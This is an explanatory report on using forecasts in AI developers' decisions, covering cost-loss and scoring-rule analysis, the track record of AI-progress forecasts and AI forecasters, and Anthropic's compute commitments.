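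This is the cost-loss rule applied to one copy at a time. With the $4 price, a copy is worth ordering if it has more than a 25% chance of selling. Developers reserving compute can use the same rule, although it is much harder to estimate the cost of a shortage or a surplus. The formula also works only if each surplus unit costs as much as the last, which isn't true when a large surplus could ruin the buyer.

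### When more information is worth paying for

The developer could also pay for research before it decides on the safeguard. Suppose a study has an even chance of moving the probability to 2% or to 14%. These must average to the current estimate of 8%, because forecasters who expected the study to raise their estimate should have raised it already. At 2%, the developer would go without the safeguard, at an average cost of $0.8 million. At 14%, it would buy the safeguard for $2 million. The average cost with the study is therefore $1.4 million, compared with $2 million for buying the safeguard now, so the study is worth $0.6 million.

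A second study would move the probability to 6% or 10%. Both are above the 5% threshold, so the developer would buy the safeguard either way, and the study would be worth nothing. With a perfect forecast, the developer would buy the safeguard only in the 8% of cases where it was needed, at an average cost of $0.16 million.

| Research | Possible results | When to buy the safeguard | Average cost, $ million | Value, $ million |
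|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | Always | 2.00 | – |
| First study | 2% or 14% | At 14% | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Second study | 6% or 10% | Always | 2.00 | 0 |
| Perfect forecast | 0% or 100% | At 100% | 0.16 | 1.84 |

The second study would make the forecast more accurate, lowering the expected Brier score from 0.0736 to 0.0732, but that doesn't help with this decision. If the safeguard cost $3.6 million, the threshold would be 9%, which is between the study's two possible results, and the study would be worth $0.2 million.

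The value of perfect information sets an upper limit on what research can be worth, even though nobody can buy perfect information. No research into this misuse can be worth more than $1.84 million to the developer. The limit is highest, at $1.9 million, when the current probability is at the threshold. It falls to $1.4 million if the probability is 30% and to $0.38 million if it is 1%.

A careful forecast is worth commissioning if it could plausibly move the probability across a threshold for action, will arrive in time, and is expected to save more than it costs. To check the first condition, managers can write down beforehand what they would do if the probability were 2%, 8% or 20%. If they would do the same thing in all three cases, they can spend the money on another question.

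Sempere thinks that few forecasting questions about AI have been tied to decisions in this way. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress opened with questions about how many papers on natural language processing would appear online by 2030 and what share of American GDP would come from software and information services. He would find it more useful to ask whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, although he concedes that this may make a worse forecasting question. But a single forecast on a general question can inform many small decisions, none of which would justify a forecast on its own.

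### Why the best score may not mean the best decisions

A developer who compares forecasters by their Brier scores is comparing losses averaged over many decision thresholds, but the developer's decision has only one threshold. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that practically every proper scoring rule averages losses this way, though the rules weight the thresholds differently.

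The calculation for the Brier score starts with a user who acts if the forecast q is above a threshold t. As a fraction of the loss L, acting when nothing happens wastes t, and failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − t more than protection would have. In the safeguard example, these are 0.05 and 0.95, or $2 million and $38 million.

Now suppose there are users at every threshold from 0 to 1. If the event doesn't happen, all the users with thresholds below q have acted for nothing. If it does happen, all those with thresholds above q have failed to act. Their losses add up to

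> ∫₀^q t dt = q²/2 if the event doesn't happen
>
> ∫_q¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²/2 if it does

Doubling these losses gives q² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − q)² if it does, which is the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives it in the same way. The logarithmic score weights the loss at each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a loss at a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one at 50%.

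A forecaster can therefore have the best average score and still do badly at the threshold that matters. Conversely, in Richardson's example of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the forecasts had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, where 0 is no better than the base rate and 1 is perfect. Yet they gave some users with low thresholds about 60% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have brought.

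The Brier score can rank two forecasters in the wrong order for a given decision. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives the example of two tests for detecting whether a cancer has spread, as it has in 20% of patients. The sensitive test finds 95% of these cases but gives a false alarm for half of the other patients. The specific test finds only half of the cases but gives a false alarm for just 5% of the other patients. When each test result is converted to the probability that the cancer has spread, the specific test has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139.

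Suppose the doctors' threshold is 5%, meaning that missing a case is 19 times as bad as treating a patient needlessly. Assel and colleagues measure net benefit, which is the share of patients treated correctly minus one-nineteenth of the share treated needlessly. The sensitive test scores 0.169, the specific test scores 0.098, and treating every patient scores 0.158. Doctors who relied on the specific test, which has the better Brier score, would therefore do worse than if they treated everyone without testing.

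Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, accept the example but think the remedy is to average over fewer thresholds. Medical guidelines disagree about whether to offer women a preventive drug when their risk of breast cancer exceeds 1.66%, 2% or 3%, but nobody proposes a threshold as high as 60%. Flores and colleagues therefore average the losses only between 1.66% and 3%. They compared four models for predicting breast cancer, one of which they had trained for a 2% threshold. That model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the lowest average loss over the range that doctors use.

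The narrower score has a drawback when the forecasters are people. It is proper but not strictly proper, so a forecaster who believes 90% can say 10% without hurting her expected score, since both are above the range. An organisation can use a strictly proper score to encourage forecasters to report what they believe, and the narrower one to choose whose forecast to use for a particular decision. If one forecaster does better at every threshold, the choice is easy. An overall score also suits someone who publishes forecasts for many users whose costs she doesn't know.

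The method of combining forecasts also matters only if it changes what someone does. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) combines forecasts of 30% and 80% in several ways. The mean is 55%, the geometric mean of odds gives 57%, and multiplying the odds, which treats the forecasts as independent evidence, gives 63%. A user with a threshold of 50% would act on any of the three, but one with a threshold of 60% would act only on the last.

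### When nobody trusts the probability

All these calculations rely on the 8% being meaningful. An 8% chance of rain is meaningful because meteorologists have checked thousands of similar forecasts, but there is no such record for the misuse of a new kind of model. One adviser may say 1% and another 30%, and neither can point to an observed frequency to show who is closer. This is often called deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on the probabilities and may not even be able to list the possible outcomes.

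Probability theory describes how an ideal reasoner would learn from evidence, provided the true explanation is among those the reasoner is considering. Sempere suspects that with AI it often isn't. As an example, he notes that observers in general, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of AI, failed to predict the rise of large language models. Forecasters can divide 100% among several possibilities that are all wrong, and they can't detect the error from the probabilities alone.

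He still thinks replacing forecasting with an alternative such as scenario planning would be a mistake. Planners who write scenarios may assume even more strongly that they know how events will unfold, and they may have no way to notice that all their scenarios are bad. A forecaster who gave 2% to something that then happened at least gets a bad score and has to explain it.

Decisions also require less precision than this objection suggests. If the advisers' estimates ranged from 6% to 30%, all would be above the 5% threshold, and the developer could buy the safeguard without resolving their disagreement. Comparing average costs is most reasonable when decisions recur, the forecasters have a record on similar questions, and the company could survive the loss. If the estimates ranged from 1% to 30% and the forecasters had no such record, the developer might want a method that relies less on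 the probability.

Minimax regret is one such method. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss the best choice would have brought in the same circumstances. The developer works out the largest regret each choice could bring and picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Regret if misuse happens | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard | 0 | 2 | 2 |
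| Go without | 38 | 0 | 38 |

The developer buys the safeguard, as it did under the cost-loss rule, but without using a probability. But in a choice like this one, minimax regret always gives the same answer as the cost-loss rule with a probability of 50%. The developer would buy any safeguard that costs less than half the loss it prevents, even if the chance of misuse were one in a million. If it faced 100 separate dangers of this size, each with a 1% chance of happening, it would spend $200 million to prevent expected losses of $40 million.

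Minimax regret can also lead to too little protection. If the safeguard cost $24 million, the developer's largest possible regret would be $24 million if it bought the safeguard and $16 million if it didn't. The developer would choose the smaller regret and so go without the safeguard, even if misuse were 90% likely and the expected loss were $36 million. The method is therefore most reasonable when protection is cheap compared with the loss, there are few such dangers, and nobody can show that the probability is below the threshold.

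In robust decision-making, analysts use what they know to set a range of plausible assumptions, test each option under many combinations of them, and look for one that does acceptably well in most. Suppose the probability could be anywhere from 1% to 30% and the loss anywhere from $20 million to $100 million. Going without the safeguard would then cost between $0.2 million and $30 million on average. Buying it for $2 million could waste up to $1.8 million but save as much as $28 million.

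The analysts also look for the assumptions under which the purchase would be a mistake. With a loss of $20 million, it would be a mistake if the probability were below 10%, and with a loss of $100 million, only if the probability were below 2%. They can test other options the same way. A filter that costs $0.5 million and stops half the harm would cost at most $0.4 million more than the expected harm it prevents. In the worst case, however, the filter and the expected harm it fails to stop would together cost $13.5 million more than the full safeguard.

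This takes a lot of work, so it suits large decisions whose consequences analysts can model at least roughly. It still requires judgment about probabilities, because someone has to decide that 1% to 30% is the plausible range. If the analysts allowed anything from 0% to 100%, they would be left comparing extreme cases, much as in minimax regret.

The developer can also postpone the decision until it knows more. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss model to cover this choice. In one example, a local government can build a flood defence now, or wait for better sea-level projections and go without protection in the meantime. It might also be able to build a defence that it can improve later, although this would probably cost more.

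Suppose the developer can wait for the first study, which will move the probability to 2% or 14%, but the safeguard will then cost $2.5 million. Waiting costs $1.65 million on average (half of $0.8 million plus half of $2.5 million), less than the $2 million for buying now. Waiting remains cheaper as long as the later price is below $3.2 million. If the developer were waiting for the second study, which can't change its decision, any price increase would make waiting a mistake. These figures leave out misuse during the wait and assume the developer could still get the safeguard ready in time.

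Jewson and colleagues' full method also needs estimates of the chance that the next forecast will cross the threshold and the chance that the event will happen even if the forecast doesn't. On real temperature forecasts, the method led to better decisions overall than three simpler ones, though the best of the three beat it in some settings. Meteorologists can use records of earlier forecasts to estimate how much a forecast is likely to change. A developer facing a new danger has no such records, but it can still work out, as above, how much the price would have to rise before waiting stopped being worthwhile.

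An option can be valuable even if nobody would use it today. At a probability of 3%, the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard. But suppose a test next month is equally likely to move the probability to 0% or 6%. At 6%, buying the safeguard for $2 million would save a net $0.4 million on average, so the right to buy it at that price next month is worth $0.2 million now. The developer could reasonably spend up to that much on design work that keeps the safeguard available. If it publishes the model's files before the test, it loses this option.

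## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI models would improve on tests and how much their developers would earn. They have also overestimated some things, particularly the public's reaction. The record covers only a few years, and many of the errors may share a cause, so it is weaker evidence about the accuracy of future forecasts than the number of forecasting questions suggests.

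### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast 172 questions about threats to humanity and to try to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results that later occurred:

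| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the other group on AI, though both groups thought each result unlikely. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and far more so than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the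 participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so a general habit of underestimating technology can't explain their errors on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

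### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the 421 sets of answers. AI Digest had recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and the respondents expected unusually fast progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

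| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
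| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, while the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing Cybench trend, and others expected developers to avoid scrutiny by not publishing high scores on a hacking test. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error.

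The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. One reason was that the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling from that figure would have given $19.2 billion, so a better starting point would have closed less than a quarter of the gap. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

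AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts of a higher rating were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. A company can also raise a rating as a precaution, so the low forecast for weapons is better evidence that respondents misjudged OpenAI's ratings than that they misjudged what an amateur could do in a laboratory. Epoch AI thinks they misjudged both, and cites research in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much models help novices.

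### Metaculus and the expert panel

Critics had claimed that Metaculus's forecasts about AI were little better than chance. Metaculus responded by scoring its forecasts on all of its resolved AI questions, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 about dates or quantities. Its staff rescaled the range of each date or quantity question to run from 0 to 1 when calculating the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

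| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, dates and quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the community | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted by past record and extremised | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| 50%, or equal probability across the range | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The more complicated method did better on the yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on the others. The critics' figure, a Brier score of 0.237, came from a small subset of the questions. Metaculus's staff also simulated a community whose probabilities were perfectly calibrated, and found that it would still score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But the simulation treated the 64 questions as independent, so it probably understated how much luck affects the score. Always saying 50% is also an easy standard to beat.

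The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of 339 experts every month, but most of the panel's long-term forecasts can't be scored yet. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time of the survey. Some of the panel's medians don't show how widely its members disagree. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports low median forecasts for a hard programming test, although a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

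The panel's experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that these are different quantities. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would also have answered 23%.

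### The 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that top human and AI forecasters had said in the summer that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one that year. The blog doesn't name the forecasters or quote the question, so the figure is unconfirmed.

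Other forecasts suggest that 5% is at least plausible. In June 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. If the chance was the same every month, that implies about 4% for the second half of 2026. Only 17 people had answered, and the question required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The expert panel's question only required AI to "substantially assist", and the median expert gave that a 60% chance by 2040.

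Whether the 5% event happened also depends on the wording. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal system had solved a problem about the equations of fluid motion. It published a written proof and a version that a computer could check. In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had found that the two didn't match, though Hansen thinks the computer-checked version solves the problem. Later that month, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that researchers had used AI to help produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and that specialists had certified the proof.

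A forecasting question that accepted computer-checked proofs could resolve as yes, while one that required peer review might stay open for years. Even a clear yes would not show that 5% was a bad forecast.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

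The organisation's staff also took part in the AI Digest survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Relative to other respondents, Vollmer's weakest forecasts were on SWE-bench Verified and the other two's were on RE-Bench, and all three had predicted faster progress than occurred. They did well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public attention, which grew more slowly than the median forecast. Across the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

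Forecasts about AI's effects on society may be more prone to this error than forecasts of test scores. The median respondent expected the share of Americans who name technology as the top problem to reach five times its 2024 level, but it rose by only about half. Some respondents had predicted more than 5%, because they expected job losses and worries about safety to alarm the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster says that AI's capabilities grow faster than they are put to use, because companies have to deal with new regulations in each city they enter. Revenue is the main evidence against this view so far, and the panel's forecasts for working hours won't resolve until 2030.

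### Many misses or one?

Forecasters who underestimated AI on mathematics, exams and reading made one mistake rather than three if they failed to foresee a single improvement in training that raised all three scores.

Statisticians can estimate how much independent evidence a set of related questions contains. Suppose there are n questions, each forecast error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error is then

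> (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent errors, the variance of the average would be s² divided by the number of questions. Correlated errors therefore give as much information as this number of independent ones:

> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors on the tournament's 38 questions had a correlation of 0.3, the effective number would be 38/12.1, or about three.

| Number of questions | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
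|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 38 | 38 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, even a million questions would count as fewer than three and a half independent ones. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the real correlation probably varies between subjects. An error about the price of hydrogen should have little to do with one about nuclear weapons, but errors about two AI tests in the same year are likely to be closely related.

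### Should forecasters now correct upward?

Astral Codex Ten describes one argument against a correction, which is that forecasters may have been unlucky once, about the overall speed of AI progress between 2022 and 2026, and may do better in future without changing their methods. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, making bad luck a very implausible explanation. If all four had a single cause, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities.

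Suppose an observer had given a 20% chance that superforecasters' methods were badly biased on AI, so that each of the four results should have been given a 50% chance. If the results were independent, they would raise her estimate of bias to more than 99%. If they had a single cause, it would rise to about 84%. The single-cause calculation for the experts, whose lowest probability was 8.6%, gives 59%. So even misses with a single cause are evidence of bias, though much weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

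These figures are still too high if people singled out AI because forecasters did badly on it. If each of ten unrelated fields has a 2.3% chance of producing a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise is about 21%.

In the more recent survey, for 2025, results on the four benchmarks with percentage scores were on average 6.6 points above the median forecasts. The standard error of that average, the typical size of its chance variation, is about 6 points if the forecast errors were independent and about 10 if their correlation was 0.3. The miss could therefore easily be chance, so it gives similar respondents little reason to raise their forecasts of test scores.

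A modest correction makes more sense for forecasters who start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, as many of the 2022 superforecasters did. Doubling the odds, for instance, would raise a 10% forecast of a new AI capability to 18%. Applying the same correction to forecasts of public opinion would be a mistake, because those were too high. Some forecasters may already have corrected themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts rated AI's expected impact on a scale where 8 means comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both the first and eighth surveys, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

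Because errors in AI forecasts are correlated, a developer with ten forecasts should bring the other seven forward if the first three outcomes arrive sooner than expected. It should also plan for the possibility that all ten are wrong in the same direction.

### How AI forecasters reached the top human level

In 2026, AI forecasters matched or nearly matched top individual forecasters on general questions. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks, AI systems answer questions about future events. Some questions use data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Superforecasters took part only once, in 2024, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

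In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* On the institute's panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. A linear extrapolation of earlier scores had suggested that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

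In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results don't prove equal accuracy, because a test with too little data would also fail to find a difference. The institute thinks the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

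Metaculus has compared people and AI forecasters on the same questions at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of its analyses, reports that a team of its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, although the margin in one quarter could have been due to chance. As of May 2026, the professionals still outperformed individual bots. The synthesis also found that good software around a model improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself.

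The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest with about 50 questions, open to people and bots. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. A bot won it on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Luck matters a great deal with so few questions, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

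### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are serious. *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams were more accurate. The AI systems have also kept improving, while the human scores date from July 2024.

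Good Judgment's Warren Hatch adds, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters didn't answer any of the same questions. The comparison therefore relies entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty. Hatch has invited the leading AI developers to a contest with the same questions, information and rules for both sides, and says none has accepted.

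The AI systems may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. On market questions, 442 of them did worse than they would have by repeating the price. None, including Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median, was reliably better than the price after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. The market questions therefore can't yet show whether Cassi AI's system or the superforecasters' median adds any information to the market price.

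Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI forecaster did no better than the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% probability, compared with a market probability in the low 90s and an AI forecast that was at one point below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but this was only one decision.

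These objections are strongest against the claim that AI forecasters match a team of superforecasters. They are weaker against the Metaculus Cup results, because people and bots answered the same questions over the same months. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment expects it to have the same flaws unless the design changes.

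### Does the skill carry over to questions about AI?

ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup cover many subjects, so a high overall score doesn't show that a system can forecast AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters with excellent general records gave the four AI results less than half the probability that the experts did. AI systems that start from base rates, as superforecasters often do, could easily make the same mistake.

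Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply for each. AI forecasters have also done worse on conditional questions, which limits their use in comparing policies.

Two AI forecasting systems can agree and both be wrong. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two of them for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with computers checking that both sides complied. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. He didn't accept the answers, partly because AI experts had beaten superforecasters on such questions. Their agreement adds little evidence, since both systems may use similar language models and draw on the same news. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the two forecasts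 would carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

### Forecasts over many years

Forecasts generally become less accurate the further ahead the events are, but accuracy declines more slowly for good forecasters. According to Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

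There is very little evidence on forecasts over longer periods. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) examined forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Borders and the set of nuclear-armed countries normally change slowly, so the result may not apply to AI, which has changed a great deal in three years.

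A good short-term record doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100.

AI systems haven't been making forecasts long enough to have a long-range track record. Researchers could in principle train a model only on old documents and ask it to predict what happened next, but any later information in the training data would spoil the test. For human forecasters, more of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

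## How much computing capacity should a developer commit to?

A developer that orders compute a year or two ahead is acting on a forecast of demand, even if nobody has written it down. Anthropic's orders are unusually well documented because the company had to disclose its contracts before it could sell shares to the public.

### Anthropic's plan for 2026

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said he wouldn't risk bankruptcy by ordering enough compute for continued tenfold growth. That would have meant ordering $1 trillion a year, or $5 trillion over the five years he assumed. He said Anthropic had instead bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds".

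He also argued that profits and losses in the industry come mainly from errors in forecasting demand. In his example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to serve customers and receives $150 billion in revenue, for a profit of $50 billion. If demand were half the forecast, revenue would be $75 billion and the developer would lose $25 billion, though it would have more compute left for research. If demand were a fifth above the forecast, the developer could take compute from research, increase revenue to $180 billion and make a profit of $80 billion.

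By May, Anthropic was short of capacity. According to the French website Clubic, Amodei said the company had planned for growth of up to tenfold a year, but revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. That is roughly a tripling in three months, since four triplings make an 81-fold increase. Starting from $10 billion in January, a tripling would have brought the run rate to about $30 billion by the end of March, compared with about $18 billion under tenfold annual growth.

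Growth then slowed. Revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 4.6-fold a year. That is close to the fivefold rate that Amodei had used in February as an example of a ruinous slowdown. The run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, only about 19% above the path of steady tenfold growth, so the plan, which had been far too low for March, was much closer for October.

Sales may have slowed more than demand, because a company short of compute can't sell to everyone who wants to buy. But thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* also mentions stronger competition from OpenAI and claims that usage normally dips in the third quarter.

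### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The table shows the commitments in the first amendment, using figures from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) and National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

| Commitments at 2 November 2026 | $ billion |
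|---|---|
| Total | 895.4 |
| Conditional or terminable | 213.8 |
| Firm (the remainder) | 681.6 |
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September | 69.8 |
| Conditional or terminable amounts due in those 12 months | 4.3 |
| Possible further payments with no fixed amount, outside the total | 150–175 |

The second amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $1 trillion that Amodei had called ruinous and refused to order was for a single year. Anthropic's commitments average about $106 billion a year until the end of 2030, roughly a tenth of that amount.

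Anthropic owes most of the money whatever happens to demand. An earlier, confidential version of the prospectus listed $518 billion of spending with six partners. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, Anthropic owed $252.5 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft regardless of usage, and another $161.2 billion was for largely non-cancellable equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom. Together these were 80% of the $518 billion.

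Anthropic's $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments are less flexible than they sound. Some of these contracts depend on whether the supplier can borrow money, find a site or obtain permits. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. If lenders become less willing to finance data centres while customers still want more AI, Anthropic could lose capacity when it needs it. And only $4.3 billion of the total falls due in the first 12 months, so these terms would do little to reduce Anthropic's spending if demand drops soon.

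### Reserves and the risk of ruin

Amodei returned to the subject in November, while he was selling shares. At a JPMorgan event on 13 November, he called compute "the deepest business dilemma that the company faces" and said that high margins and cash make the bet less risky (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*). He added that Anthropic tends to buy on the low side and order more if demand exceeds its projections (Infobae, 2026, *A seis días de salir a bolsa, director de Anthropic dijo que*). On 19 November, the first day of trading, he said the $900 billion commitment looked less large beside the company's cash and revenue (界面, 2026, *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺*).

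A rough calculation supports him, within limits. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which also reported a $26 billion private placement. The public offering should add another $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, for a total of about $237 billion. To pay the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 without new borrowing or cancellations, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $50 billion a year, even if it had no other costs.

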